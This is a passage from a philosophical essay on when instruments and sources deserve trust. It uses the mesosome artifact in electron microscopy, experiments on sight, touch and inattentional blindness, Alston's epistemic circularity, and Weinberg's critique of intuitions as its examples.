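Over the next decade the evidence turned against the mesosome. M. T. Silva had already reported in 1971 that varying the osmium treatment changed the internal membranes of several species. In 1976 Silva and colleagues reported extensive microscopic and biochemical experiments on how mesosomes vary with fixation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* says that several experiments showed that the fixatives directly damaged biological membranes. Such damage could plausibly explain how fixation made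 folds in a cell that had stopped growing, which Nanninga's proposal about metabolism had not explained.

Hans Ebersold, Jean-Louis Cordier and Peter Lüthy put their conclusion in the title of a 1981 paper, *Bacterial Mesosomes: Method Dependent Artifacts*. But someone who believed mesosomes were real could accept that their appearance depended on the method, because some methods can fail to reveal a real structure. To decide between the two explanations, biologists needed a method that used no fixative and could still be trusted to show a folded membrane if there was one.

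Jacques Dubochet, who later shared the Nobel Prize with Henderson, had such a method. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, Dubochet, McDowell and colleagues (1983) froze bacteria so that the water formed a glass instead of crystals, cut the cells into thin sections, and looked at the sections. They did not fix, stain or dry the cells. They concluded that mesosomes are artifacts that "appear in large numbers during osmium fixation".

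Cutting the cells matters here as much as leaving out the fixative. Higgins and Daneo-Moore's explanation depended on a break crossing a mesosome and leaving nothing recognisable, but a frozen section shows the membranes it crosses. Dubochet and colleagues could resolve the bacterial envelope to about 3 nanometres, and in *Staphylococcus aureus* they could see both layers of a membrane only 5.5 nanometres thick. If the membrane around the cell was clear in cross-section, a bag full of similar membrane in the middle of the cell should have been too.

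Suppose again that a biologist starts with even odds that mesosomes are artifacts. If mesosomes exist in living cells, good frozen sections have perhaps a 0.1 chance of failing to show them. If fixation creates them, that chance is perhaps 0.95. Finding none then raises the probability that they are artifacts from 0.5 to about 0.90. These figures are invented, but the two hypotheses predict very different results for frozen sections, which they did not for freeze-fracture.

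The same pictures also show that a structure can be present in a cell and still be hard to see in frozen sections. A bacterium's DNA lies in a region called the nucleoid, which stands out clearly in fixed and stained cells. In the frozen sections of growing bacteria, the nucleoid was ill-defined and hardly differed from its surroundings, and it became clearer when Dubochet's group fixed or stained the cells. The mesosome had shown the same pattern, yet every bacterium has DNA. The nucleoid had about the same density as the material around it, which was an independent reason to expect it to be hard to see. Nobody had a comparable reason for the mesosome's membranes, and other membranes were visible in the same cells.

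Freezing might conceivably have flattened the mesosomes, since all the evidence against them came from frozen cells. This is difficult to rule out entirely, but freezing would have had to destroy one membrane and leave its neighbour intact to within a few nanometres. The knife also severely damaged Dubochet's sections, but the damage always followed the direction of the cut, so people could recognise it and allow for it. The folds that osmium tetroxide produced had no similar feature to show that they were artefacts.

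### Three accounts of how biologists decided

In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued that the mesosome is a counterexample to the idea that agreement among methods shows what is real. Culp (1994) summarises his case in *Defending Robustness*. For 15 years, microscopists treated pictures from a variety of preparations as evidence for mesosomes, and then concluded that the preparations had produced the mesosomes. Agreement did not help them "decide reliably between conflicting observations". Rasmussen compared the episode with the dispute over Weber's gravitational waves, because he thought biologists were judging experiments by whether they gave the expected result. In 2001 he went further and argued that the biologists' standards kept changing.

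The 1974 study partly supports him. Freeze-fracture had a reputation as a baseline technique because it required so little preparation. When it failed to show mesosomes, Higgins and Daneo-Moore blamed the technique, whereas Nanninga suspected the fixative. Each was using a view about mesosomes to help judge a method, as Collins's regress predicts.

But biologists could avoid this circularity, because they could find out whether yeast survives freezing, whether a fixative damages membranes and whether glycerol changes how an outer membrane breaks without first deciding whether mesosomes exist. Higgins and Daneo-Moore did the last of these tests themselves, and the result went against them. The early agreement between techniques was also weaker evidence than it looked, because much of it came from methods that shared a fixative. The fixative doesn't explain all the agreement, since mesosomes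 also seemed to appear in Nanninga's first pictures of unfixed cells and in the cells treated with glycerol. Perhaps several kinds of rough treatment can fold a bacterial membrane, in which case methods with no chemical in common could still share an error.

Sylvia Culp replied that Rasmussen had read too little of the research. She argues in *Defending Robustness* that microscopists used the robustness of the data as a criterion, and that the more robust body of data eventually counted against the mesosome. On her account, they were right to accept mesosomes while varied and independent evidence supported them, and to drop them when the evidence against them became stronger.

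The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this requires a way to measure which of two conflicting bodies of evidence is more robust, and that nobody has produced one. The objection is fair, since a count of techniques in 1974 might well have favoured the mesosome. Culp's conclusion is easier to defend if one asks which errors each technique could have introduced. The evidence for mesosomes came largely from cells that had been fixed, chilled or soaked in glycerol, and any of these treatments might have folded the membrane. By 1983 the evidence against them came from fracturing and from frozen sections. Fracturing could miss a membrane it cut across, but frozen sections did not have this weakness.

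Robert Hudson thinks agreement among methods played no part in how biologists judged mesosomes. In *Mesosomes* (1999), he proposes that they used *reliable process reasoning*, trusting a result to the extent that they had reason to think the process behind it represents things faithfully. They believed in mesosomes while they thought fixation was reliable, and stopped when experiments showed that it damages membranes. Hudson argues that if they had insisted on agreement, they would never have believed in mesosomes. In *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003), he went back to the articles Rasmussen had used and found the same method of reasoning throughout, whereas Rasmussen had found constant change.

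This account fits the later papers very well. Dubochet and colleagues defended their pictures by explaining which artifacts their procedure avoids and how to recognise the ones it causes. The account also fits the 1974 paper, which is mostly about what fixatives and fractures do to cells. It is less helpful in explaining how anyone knows that a process is reliable. Biologists in 1960 trusted osmium fixation mainly because it gave clear and repeatable pictures, but their reasons turned out to be inadequate.

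Hudson later extended his view in a book, *Seeing Things*, which Stegenga reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. According to Stegenga, Hudson uses "reliable process reasoning" in the book to mean relying on the single most reliable method available, and says that scientists can safely ignore the others. Stegenga objects that this would throw away evidence. He gives the example of a doctor who looks only at one small randomised trial, which finds that a drug reduces the risk of death by 2%, and ignores ten large studies of a less trusted kind, which find that it raises the risk by 1%.

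The mesosome gives a further reason to keep the less reliable method. If microscopists had stopped looking at fixed cells, mesosomes would have disappeared from their pictures, but they could not have explained why they had seen them for twenty years. They identified the cause by comparing fixed with unfixed cells. The philosopher Marcel Weber thinks that showing mesosomes to be artifacts was just an ordinary experiment about cause and effect, in which the cause was the fixative. This seems the most natural description of the work, but biologists had to show more than that fixation causes mesosomes to appear in pictures. Nanninga's comparison had already shown that in 1971, a result that fit both of his readings. They still had to show that fixation causes the folds themselves.

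Hudson also describes what he calls *targeted testing*, in which scientists who can't choose between two hypotheses look for independent evidence about whether one of their methods works. He distinguishes this from seeking agreement among methods. The distinction is hard to maintain for the frozen sections, because they were a new, independent method and were valuable for removing a specific doubt about an old one. Schupbach would say much the same about any useful second detection. So Culp and Hudson may disagree less about what convinced microscopists than about what to call it. Stegenga concludes that agreement among methods is useful but fallible, and the case supports this.

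Repeatability misled biologists most. Seven experiments agreed to within five percentage points, but they were excellent evidence only that fixed cells contain mesosomes. Agreement between methods was misleading where the methods shared a treatment. Biologists could not see the error in the images, because a mesosome looked as sharp as the membrane next to it. They corrected it with a method that left out the suspect step, supported by some understanding of what that step does to membranes.

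### Folds in damaged bacteria

Mesosomes still appear in the scientific literature. A 2022 study, *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid*, examined *B. subtilis* after 12 hours of exposure to diaphorin, which slows its growth. The treated cells had rough, damaged surfaces and often contained structures like mesosomes, which filled some cells but were not conspicuous in untreated ones. The study acknowledges that fixatives can produce mesosomes, but notes that other researchers have often found them to be more common in bacteria exposed to antibiotics or antimicrobial peptides (small proteins, such as defensins, that organisms use to kill microbes).

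If fixation alone caused the folds, treated and untreated cells should have had about the same number, so the drug must contribute something. It might fold the membrane while the cell is alive, or it might weaken the membrane so that a fixative folds it more easily. These possibilities resemble Nanninga's two readings and can be distinguished in the same way, by freezing treated cells without fixing them and checking for folds.

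Neither answer would bring back the organelle of the 1960s, which healthy bacteria were supposed to need for dividing or producing energy. The verdict of 1983 is well supported for healthy cells, but it doesn't show that a bacterial membrane can never fold inwards. A fold that appears mainly in poisoned cells could be a useful sign of damage, even if the fixative helped to make it. An artifact can still carry information about the specimen, as red pupils in a flash photograph do about how wide the person's pupils were.

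A few biologists still defend mesosomes as normal structures. *Mesosomes associated with hydrogen peroxide in bacteria* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2017) describes them as real parts of bacteria involved in several basic processes. A link with hydrogen peroxide would not establish this, because peroxide can damage membranes and could change how they respond to a fixative. The effect of chloramphenicol on mesosome size was open to the same objection in 1974.

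Most microscopists now treat the mesosome as a reason to check whether a structure is an artifact of preparation. When researchers found stacks of membrane-covered discs in an Antarctic bacterium, their 2013 paper, *The Stack*, cautioned that such structures might be artifacts and listed mesosomes among the most common ones produced by older preparation methods. The 2021 paper on folded membranes tested for artifacts more directly, by comparing similar samples prepared by chemical fixation and by high-pressure freezing. The researchers repeatedly found tangled membranes in the fixed samples but never in the frozen ones, and suggested that fixation had dried out the spaces between the membranes and crumpled them.

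## Perception judged as an instrument

The biologists who argued about the mesosome all saw a folded membrane in the photographs and disagreed only about how it had got there. Nearly every check on an instrument ends like this, with somebody looking at a picture, a needle or a number. Trusting instruments therefore depends on trusting the senses, and we can judge the senses by the same standards we use for a microscope.

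Seeing is less direct than it feels, because many steps of processing lie between light striking the retina and the recognition of an object. Bechtel concludes that evaluating perception raises many of the same problems as evaluating instruments. He compares scientists' disputes over artifacts to the rare disputes people have about what they saw. If two birdwatchers disagree about whether a distant bird is an eagle, they will probably look again to see if the white patch is still on its tail, borrow a telescope, and consider whether eagles live nearby. Biologists assessed the first pictures of cells in much the same way, asking whether a pattern was repeatable, whether other techniques gave the same result, and whether it fitted a plausible theory. Their task was harder than the birdwatchers', who have been testing their eyes all their lives.

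### Sight and touch

The senses can corroborate one another, and in 2002 the vision scientists Marc Ernst and Martin Banks measured how people combine sight and touch. Four people judged the height of a computer-simulated bar about 55 millimetres tall. They saw it in depth through stereo glasses and felt it with a finger and thumb attached to motorised devices that pushed back as a solid bar would. Because the bar was simulated, the experimenters could make it look one height and feel another.

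The experimenters first tested each sense alone. People could usually tell which of two bars was taller by sight, with a clear picture, if the heights differed by 4%, and by touch if they differed by 8.5%. When the experimenters added a lot of visual noise, people needed a difference of about 20% to tell by sight.

If the errors of the two senses are independent and neither sense is biased, the most precise way to combine them is to count each in proportion to one over its variance. The weight for sight is then

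*w* = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

and touch gets the rest. Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of repeated estimates by sight and by touch. The variance of the combined estimate is σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). Suppose the standard deviations are 1 millimetre for sight and 2 for touch. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so a bar that looks 56 millimetres tall and feels 51 should seem to be 55. The combined variance is 0.8, a little better than the variance of 1 for sight alone.

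People came close to following this rule. They relied mostly on sight when the picture was clear and mostly on touch when it was very noisy, even though the noise changed unpredictably from one trial to the next. Their combined judgments were also about as precise as the rule predicts. Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, extended the finding from size to shape. Ernst (2006) mentions a simpler benefit, that either sense can take over when the other is missing or degraded.

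But combining two sources does not check one against the other. The seen and felt heights in the 2002 experiment differed by up to 6 millimetres, and none of the four people noticed. Like averaging the readings of a balance, the weighting rule reduces scatter but does not correct bias. If a lens made the bar look 5 millimetres too tall, someone who gave sight a weight of 0.8 would overestimate its height by 4 millimetres, though her estimates would vary less than with sight alone.

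Sight can even distort touch, the sense we would use to check it. In a 1964 experiment, people grasped a square while looking at it through a lens that made it look like a rectangle, and they perceived it almost entirely as the shape they saw. Touch did not provide an independent check while their eyes were open. Someone who doubts her eyes should therefore close them before feeling the object, much as the Event Horizon Telescope's imaging teams worked without contact so that they would not influence one another's results.

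Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, found that people can still access the separate estimates from sight and touch after combining them, but lose the separate estimates when they combine two cues within sight, such as two cues to depth. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) found that the combination of sight and touch was close to ideal when the seen and felt objects were in the same place, and further from ideal when they were apart. This is sensible, since signals from different places probably come from different objects.

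### Agreement between people

The senses also do fairly well on internal coherence, though Perrin objects that people don't always agree. A fire engine that looks red to one person may look rusty brown to someone who is colour-blind. Perception fails if a source must produce complete agreement, and Perrin thinks any lower threshold would be arbitrary. That would be a problem if sources had to pass or fail, but a source can be more or less coherent without a threshold.

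The colour-blind man can also check with his own eyes that the other person sees a difference he can't. He writes "R" on the backs of ten red cards and "B" on the backs of ten brown ones, all of which look the same to him from the front, and shuffles them. She sorts them by colour, and he turns them over to read the letters. Someone who tossed a coin for each card would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts.

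Agreement is less helpful with illusions, which are much like the regular artifacts of a microscope. Norton (2025), in *Experience Generalized*, prints a still picture that seems to many viewers to roll like waves. Viewers can expose the mistake by holding a pencil point against one of the shapes and seeing that the shape never moves away from it, but not by looking again or asking a friend.

### Failures that sight reveals and failures it hides

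Weinberg's model for detectable margins was sight, and people can tell when darkness, glare or fog makes it fail. But they don't normally notice the blind spot, a patch in each eye with no light receptors, where the optic nerve leaves the retina. To find it, someone can close her left eye, stare at a mark on the wall from 60 centimetres away, and move a small coin slowly to the right of the mark. The coin disappears about 16 centimetres from it. The wall seems to continue across the gap, and with both eyes open each eye covers the other's blind spot, so people can go through life without suspecting that they have one.

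People can also miss something in plain view while attending to something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The best-known demonstration, *Gorillas in our midst* (Simons and Chabris, 1999), used a 75-second video of two teams, one in white and one in black, passing basketballs. Viewers counted one team's passes. About 45 seconds in, a woman either carrying an open umbrella or wearing a gorilla suit took five seconds to walk through the players. Of the 192 viewers, 46% failed to report her, even when the experimenters finally asked whether they had seen a gorilla or a woman with an umbrella.

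Some of the videos superimposed separate films, which made the players look transparent, but a third of the viewers still missed the event in the videos that looked ordinary. In another version, the gorilla stopped among the players, faced the camera and thumped its chest, and six of 12 viewers missed it.

Knowing about inattentional blindness does not prevent it. Simons writes in Smithsonian Magazine's *But Did You See the Gorilla?* that he made a sequel to the gorilla video in 2010 for viewers who expected a gorilla. They watched for it so intently that they missed other unexpected events.

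A second observer can help, especially one with a different task. Among viewers counting the white team's passes, 27% noticed the gorilla, compared with 58% of those counting the black team's, probably because the gorilla was black too. If two observers notice or miss things independently, both will miss the gorilla 53% of the time when they both follow the white team, but 31% of the time when they follow different teams.

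#### How much people see when they say they saw nothing

Experiments like these rely on people to report whether they noticed anything, and someone who is unsure may say no. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues therefore asked further questions in five experiments with more than 25,000 people (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 2025).

In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared on one side for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The experimenters then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on. Sixty-eight of the 107, or 64%, were right, though only about half would have been right by guessing if none of them had seen the line.

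In a larger experiment, 204 people who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing also did better than chance, at a level corresponding to about 60% correct. In another experiment, an orange or green shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often white squares bounced off the edges. Those who denied noticing the shape were slightly better than chance at naming its colour and form, but not at saying which side it had been on.

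People were also biased towards saying they had noticed nothing. In the experiment with the coloured shape, 29% of those shown the shape said they noticed nothing, while only 7% of those not shown it said they noticed something.

One *eLife* reviewer of the paper by Nartker and colleagues thought the effect was modest. In the first experiment, 39 people chose the wrong side, so about 39 of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. That leaves 29 people who may have seen something. Counting them as having noticed the line lowers the rate of blindness from 28.6% to 20.9%. By the same method, the usual question overstated blindness by 1 to 8 percentage points in most comparisons. Nartker and colleagues reject this calculation because it divides people into those who saw the line and those who didn't, whereas they think seeing comes in degrees.

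The same reviewer doubted the result for people who were highly confident they had noticed nothing. Eighteen of these 204 people said they were also highly confident about which side the line was on, which suggests that some had misread the questions. Fourteen of the 18 chose the correct side. By a rough calculation from the published figures, about 57% of the other 186 were correct, which is weak evidence that confident people saw anything. Another reviewer suggested that the line might have influenced people's guesses without their being aware of it.

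Whether these people consciously saw the line matters a great deal for theories of consciousness, but much less for judging sight as an instrument. On every account, their eyes took in information that they did not report, and nothing warned them that they were missing something. A driver who hasn't noticed a child stepping into the road gains little from being able to guess the correct side 64% of the time afterwards.

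### What a theory of vision has added

As Perrin points out, people rightly trusted their eyes long before they could explain sight. Euclid and many others thought that the eye sends out rays, and only in 1604 did Kepler work out that the eye forms an upside-down image on the retina. Perrin also thinks the science of vision is less complete than Weinberg suggests, because nobody can explain why conscious experience accompanies seeing. But people don't need that explanation to predict when their eyes will go wrong.

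People could correct some faults of eyesight before they had a theory of how the corrections worked. Italian craftsmen were making spectacles about three centuries before Kepler explained how they work. A long-sighted monk knew that his book was blurred and could try lenses until one helped.

Theory has helped more in finding failures of perception that people don't notice. Everyone has blind spots, for example, but it was anatomy that led someone to look for them. In the 1660s the French physicist Edme Mariotte noticed while dissecting eyes that the optic nerve enters to one side of the centre. To find out what happens to light that falls there, he fixed two small discs of paper to a wall, stared at one, and backed away until the other disappeared.

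Theory also helps with failures that are obvious but hard to correct by trial and error. In the 1820s the astronomer George Airy found that his left eye stretched points of light into lines. He worked out that the eye bent light more strongly in one direction than another, and had a lens made to cancel the difference.

### Using the senses to test the senses

Mariotte had to look at the discs to discover that his eyes were faulty. Relying on the senses to test themselves may seem harmless when the result is unfavourable, but using them to show that they are reliable is more suspicious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recalls that the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared this to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

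The philosopher William Alston argued that any defence of sense perception relies on sense perception. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), he imagines someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Another person can check by looking or by consulting a photograph, but someone has to look at the photograph. If a second instrument reads the photograph, someone has to read that instrument. Appealing to successful predictions based on the senses, or to agreement between observers, doesn't help, because people have to look to find out whether a prediction came true and listen to find out whether others agree.

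Alston called this *epistemic circularity*. People have to trust their senses to accept the argument's premises, even though the reliability of the senses is not one of those premises.

Alston did not think this circularity makes the argument worthless. If people can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that sight is reliable, a long record of correct observations can justify the conclusion that it is. He argued that requiring the proof first would lead to a regress, because whatever supported the proof would need support too. But in *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993) he admitted that this offers "a stone instead of bread", since a believer in crystal balls could also say that if crystal-gazing is reliable, gazers can use it to establish its reliability. According to *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva, 2016), he came to emphasise that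 such arguments don't help people separate reliable sources from unreliable ones and can't persuade someone who doubts the source.

#### The senses can fail their own tests

One reply is that the senses can fail a test that relies on the senses, unlike Roxanne's fuel gauge, which could not fail when she compared it only with itself. A wall that looks solid might offer no resistance to a hand, and two people counting the chairs in a room might disagree every time. Two crystal-gazers in separate rooms would probably fail a test like that. Alston also gave weight to this, and used the term "significant self-support" for a practice whose own results support it in ways that were not guaranteed.

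Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.5 probability that her senses are reliable, a 0.4 probability that they are wrong in haphazard ways, and a 0.1 probability that they deceive her consistently, as in a long and orderly dream. Then a great many tests come out well. The probability of that result is 0.9 if her senses are reliable or the deception is consistent, but 0.001 if the errors are haphazard. Afterwards, the probability is 0.83 that her senses are reliable, 0.17 that the deception is consistent, and almost zero that the errors are haphazard. The tests were worth doing because they nearly ruled out haphazard error, but reliable senses are still five times as probable as consistent deception, the same ratio as before the tests.

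A sceptic can also ask how she knows that the tests came out well. This calculation requires only that they seemed to come out well, but she still has to trust her memory of them.

#### Each sense can check the others

The other reply is that people don't have to use sight to test sight. A straight stick looks bent where it enters the water, but people feel no bend when they run a hand along it. This check relies on an assumption about touch, not on eyes being good at judging sticks.

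Alston conceded that a particular judgment may require only a narrow assumption, such as that sight is reliable about typewriters. But he pointed out that a general defence of the senses has to cover all of them, and the narrow assumptions then add up to the general assumption that the senses are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same difficulty as a chain. If sight needs support from touch, and touch from hearing, people will eventually return to a sense they have already used, because the number of senses is limited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Perception* similarly says that all evidence for the reliability of perception seems to rely on other perceptions.

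Checking the senses against one another is still circular, but it gives better evidence than checking one sense against itself. Eyes respond to light and fingers to pressure, so they will seldom make the same mistake about a stick by chance. But the senses could share a fault, just as the pictures of blood platelets could have shared a fault in the slices. All the senses depend on the same brain, and in a dream sight and touch agree about things that aren't there. A biologist who suspects the slices can prepare the next sample differently, but nobody can replace their own brain to check their senses in the same way.

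These replies give people good reason to trust a particular sense on a particular question, and a way to find and correct many of its errors. They would not persuade someone who doubts all the senses at once, and it is hard to see what could. Alston's eventual answer was partly practical. Internet Infidels notes that he found the same circularity in memory, introspection and reasoning, and looked for a practical justification for continuing to use them. The sceptic's doubt applies equally to good and bad microscopes, so it doesn't help a biologist choose between them.

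A specific reason to doubt a perception calls for a check against another source. If a patient has taken a drug that often causes hallucinations, she can't find out whether there is a spider on the ceiling by looking harder. She needs a source that the drug is less likely to have affected, such as a nurse, although she must still trust her hearing when the nurse answers.

### What gives the senses their authority

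Norton argues that experience has authority because a continuous physical process connects people with the thing they want to know about. Human sense organs were once the best way to make that connection, but often they no longer are. He therefore rejects a conclusion people might draw from Alston's argument, that the senses are the final authority and instruments only assist them.

His main example is chemistry. In 1836 James Marsh published a test that could find traces of arsenic in a suspect meal or a dead man's stomach. The test turned the arsenic into a gas, which the chemist identified by the colour of its flame and a smell like garlic. Machines now do nearly all such tests. Norton once worked in an oil refinery where engineers had to clear every trace of hydrogen from hot vessels before letting in oxygen, or the unit could explode. Hydrogen has no smell, so they sent samples to a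 laboratory for a machine to analyse.

Norton is right that an eye or a nose has no special authority just because it is part of a person. But a continuous physical connection to the target is not enough to make an instrument trustworthy. The loose cable at OPERA was part of an unbroken chain from the neutrinos to the computer, and it still made the neutrinos seem too fast. Norton also says that the process must reflect the target faithfully, and that people must be able to tell the target's real properties from artifacts. Those two conditions are much harder to satisfy than continuity, and testing whether an eye meets them takes the same kinds of evidence as testing a machine.

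Alston would rightly add that someone still has to read the laboratory's result, so the machine doesn't remove the circularity. But it relies much less on the senses. Marsh's chemist needed training to recognise the flame and the smell, and the smell was gone by the time anyone wanted to check. Almost anyone can read a printed number, and a colleague can read it again.

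## Whether a source that fails these standards should be distrusted

Nobody can defend the senses without relying on them, yet people are right to trust most of what they see. A critic of another source therefore can't object merely that it is sometimes wrong or that its only defence is circular, because both are true of eyesight. When Weinberg challenged philosophers' intuitions in 2007, he wanted an objection that wouldn't also apply to eyesight. He proposed that people should not trust a source if they can't detect and correct its errors reasonably well, even if the source is mostly right.

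An intuition here is a judgment that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from anything else. Philosophers often test theories against intuitions. Many held, for example, that knowledge is justified true belief, until Edmund Gettier described cases in 1963 that seemed to refute this. In a later case of the same kind, Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for years, so Bob believes that she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone stole the Buick and that Jill replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. Bob's belief is true and justified, but most philosophers have the intuition that he doesn't know that Jill drives an American car.

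Weinberg objected to intuitions about "esoteric, unusual, far-fetched, or generally outlandish" cases, such as the zombies imagined by the philosopher David Chalmers, which are physically identical to people but have no conscious experience. According to Seeger, he exempted logic and mathematics, the everyday use of concepts, and the intuitions about justification that his own argument needs.

As Perrin explains, Weinberg defends the principle by arguing that people who can't tell when a source goes wrong don't know how to use it carefully and have no clear way to settle disagreements about its results. Weinberg also thought that perception has such a good record that people should look to it for rules about using evidence.

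### How intuitions do on the four marks

Weinberg thought that intuitions about strange cases lack external corroboration because there may be "no area outside of philosophy" that bears on them. For example, no experiment could show whether zombies are possible. He saw intuitions about justification differently. Addington explains in *Tower to Agora* (2021) that scientists have tried many standards of good reasoning over the centuries, and historians can see what results each gave.

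Weinberg questioned the internal coherence of intuition, citing surveys in which people from different cultures and social classes judged the same cases differently. He also objected that we lack a theoretical understanding of intuition, since nobody has a working account of its psychology or neurology.

He also thought intuitions lack detectable margins. Philosophers have no standard way to report how tentative an intuition is, and he described intuition as basically a "1-bit signal" that gives only a yes or a no. People notice when a room is too dark to see in, but it is unclear whether philosophical zombies are too strange for intuition to judge reliably.

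This is probably the weakest of his verdicts. Perrin points out that philosophers do call some intuitions strong and others unclear. The philosopher Jennifer Nagel drew on work by the psychologist Asher Koriat, who found that the more confident people are in an intuitive judgment, the more likely they are to make it again and the more likely others are to agree. Addington objects that people are often overconfident, and suggests that they need a diverse community of critics to correct this. But even if confidence follows agreement as Koriat found, it would reveal only some errors. If nine people in ten shared a mistaken intuition, those nine would be highly confident in it.

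### The surveys

In *Experimental Philosophy*, Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen describe a movement of philosophers who use empirical methods, often to study laypeople's judgments about concepts such as knowledge. In one of its founding studies, published in 2001, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich asked undergraduates from different cultural backgrounds whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it. Seventeen of 66 Western students (26%) answered that he really knows, as did 13 of 23 East Asian students (57%) and 14 of 23 students with roots in the Indian subcontinent (61%).

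In another of their cases, a man at a zoo correctly identifies a zebra, although he could not have distinguished it from a cleverly painted mule. Of the Western students, 19 of 62 (31%) said that he really knows it is a zebra, as did 12 of 24 students (50%) from the Indian group.

The groups were small. With 23 people, a result of 57% has a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 74%. If three of the East Asian students had instead answered "only believes", the difference from the Western students would not have been statistically significant.

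Later studies mostly failed to find the difference, and by 2015 Weinberg acknowledged that the 2001 results had not replicated well. In 2017 a large team that included Machery and Stich reported on Gettier cases at 24 sites in 23 countries, in 17 languages, and found that the judgment philosophers usually make is widespread. The field as a whole has a better record. Twenty research teams in eight countries repeated 40 of its studies dating from 2003 to 2015, and about 70% of the results held up.

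People's judgments about a case can depend on which case they read before it, a result Weinberg counts among the successful replications. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Weinberg asked people about a man knocked out by a falling rock. The blow rewired his brain so that, without his realising it, his estimates of the temperature are always right. People were less willing to say that he knows the temperature if they had just read about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing if they had just read about a clear case of ignorance. A balance would be similarly faulty if its readings depended on what it had weighed before, and its owner might never notice if she always weighed things in the same order.

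The failed replications remove much of Weinberg's original evidence that intuitions differ between cultures, but they don't show that the intuitions are correct, because people everywhere could make the same mistake. The surveys also always had limited bearing on his argument, because a case about a friend's car is ordinary, and whether people agree about it tells us little about their intuitions on outlandish cases such as zombies.

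### Evidence without error-checking

In 2010 the philosopher Thomas Grundmann replied that a source can provide evidence without being hopeful. To take an invented example, suppose a sealed box indicates whether a rock contains a certain mineral that nothing else can detect, and it is right 95% of the time both when the mineral is present and when it is absent. If the chance that a rock contains the mineral is 0.5, a positive result raises it to 0.95. Anyone who knew these figures would be foolish to ignore the box just because she couldn't catch its mistakes.

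Weinberg could ask how the box's owner came to know what she knows about it. Somebody must have tested the box on rocks whose contents were already known, which is a form of corroboration. If nobody has tested it, the box may be just as reliable, but its owner can't tell it from a useless one. A reliabilist would say that she has good evidence anyway, as Roxanne does when she reads her fuel gauge. That may be right as an account of evidence, but it doesn't help the owner choose between two untested boxes.

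Grundmann also argued that intuitions come close to being hopeful if they are reliable. Disagreement, for example, could reveal mistakes. If 11 philosophers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority will be wrong only about 1% of the time, so a philosopher with a mistaken intuition will usually be outvoted. Weinberg's challenge then reduces to the claim that intuitions are too unstable to be reliable. Grundmann thought the surveys had not established this about philosophers, since most of the people surveyed had no philosophical training.

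This hypothesis was reasonable, but psychologists and philosophers have since tested it, and the evidence is mostly against it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order of cases affected professional philosophers' moral judgments too, despite their training and even when they had time to reflect. Such an effect also undermines the calculation about the majority, because 11 people who read the cases in the same order may all make the same mistake. Weinberg expects that training does protect philosophers on some topics, but he points out that only experiments could show which.

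### Seeger's dilemma

Seeger questions what Weinberg means by corroboration. If he means that another source must directly support the same claim, then logic seems to fail this standard along with philosophy. Most people find it obvious that if it is raining, then it is not the case that it is not raining, but it is hard to think of a source other than intuition that could confirm this. Weinberg could hardly argue for anything without logic. He would also have to be sceptical about philosophy in general, because if intuition is the only source of evidence on philosophical questions and people shouldn't trust it, they can't answer any of those questions. Seeger allows that Weinberg could say instead that philosophers have not *yet* found or used another source, but this is a much weaker charge.

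If indirect corroboration is enough, logic and mathematics pass easily, because nearly all of science depends on them. But then philosophical intuitions may pass too. Seeger points out that courts rely on intuitions about blame, causation and personal identity. He also mentions the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between "selection of" and "selection for", which has helped biologists understand evolution. Sober imagined a toy with holes that let only the smallest balls fall through. If the smallest balls are all green, there is selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* small size. Similarly, natural selection can spread a useless trait because it comes with a useful one.

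The dilemma shows that Weinberg hadn't proved that philosophical intuitions lack corroboration, but some successes are better evidence than others. If engineers used bad arithmetic, their bridges would fall down, and nobody would need an intuition about arithmetic to notice. But if a court relied on a mistaken intuition about blame, its verdicts might look satisfactory to everyone who shared the intuition. Sober's distinction had to prove useful to biologists, but its success supports only that distinction and gives little support to intuitions about zombies. On this reading, philosophers would have to look for corroboration one topic at a time, and they would probably find it for some intuitions.

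### Whether the principle condemns too much

Brown (2013), in *Intuitions, evidence and hopefulness*, considers several replies to the surveys, including that they asked the wrong people or for the wrong sort of judgment. She thinks a more promising reply is that the challenge leads to a much wider scepticism. After examining Weinberg's attempt to avoid this, she concludes that experimental philosophers have not yet raised a problem for philosophical intuition in particular.

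Distrusting every source that fails these standards could mean distrusting ordinary memories. Suppose a woman remembers thinking about her sister on the bus this morning. She told nobody and wrote nothing down, so nobody can check the memory, but it would be absurd to tell her not to trust it. Weinberg could answer that memory in general is hopeful because people can check many other memories, but a philosopher could then say the same of intuition, because people can check their intuitions about arithmetic. Whether a source passes seems to depend on how broadly one describes it.

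The best answer is to ask whether the cases people can check resemble the cases they can't in the ways that affect error. A memory of this morning's thoughts is probably much like a memory of this morning's breakfast. It is far less clear that judging whether zombies are possible is like adding two numbers. Galileo's critics similarly doubted whether towers were a good test for lunar mountains. This approach lets us trust the memory without trusting every intuition, but it replaces Weinberg's simple principle with a judgment about resemblance that people will often dispute.

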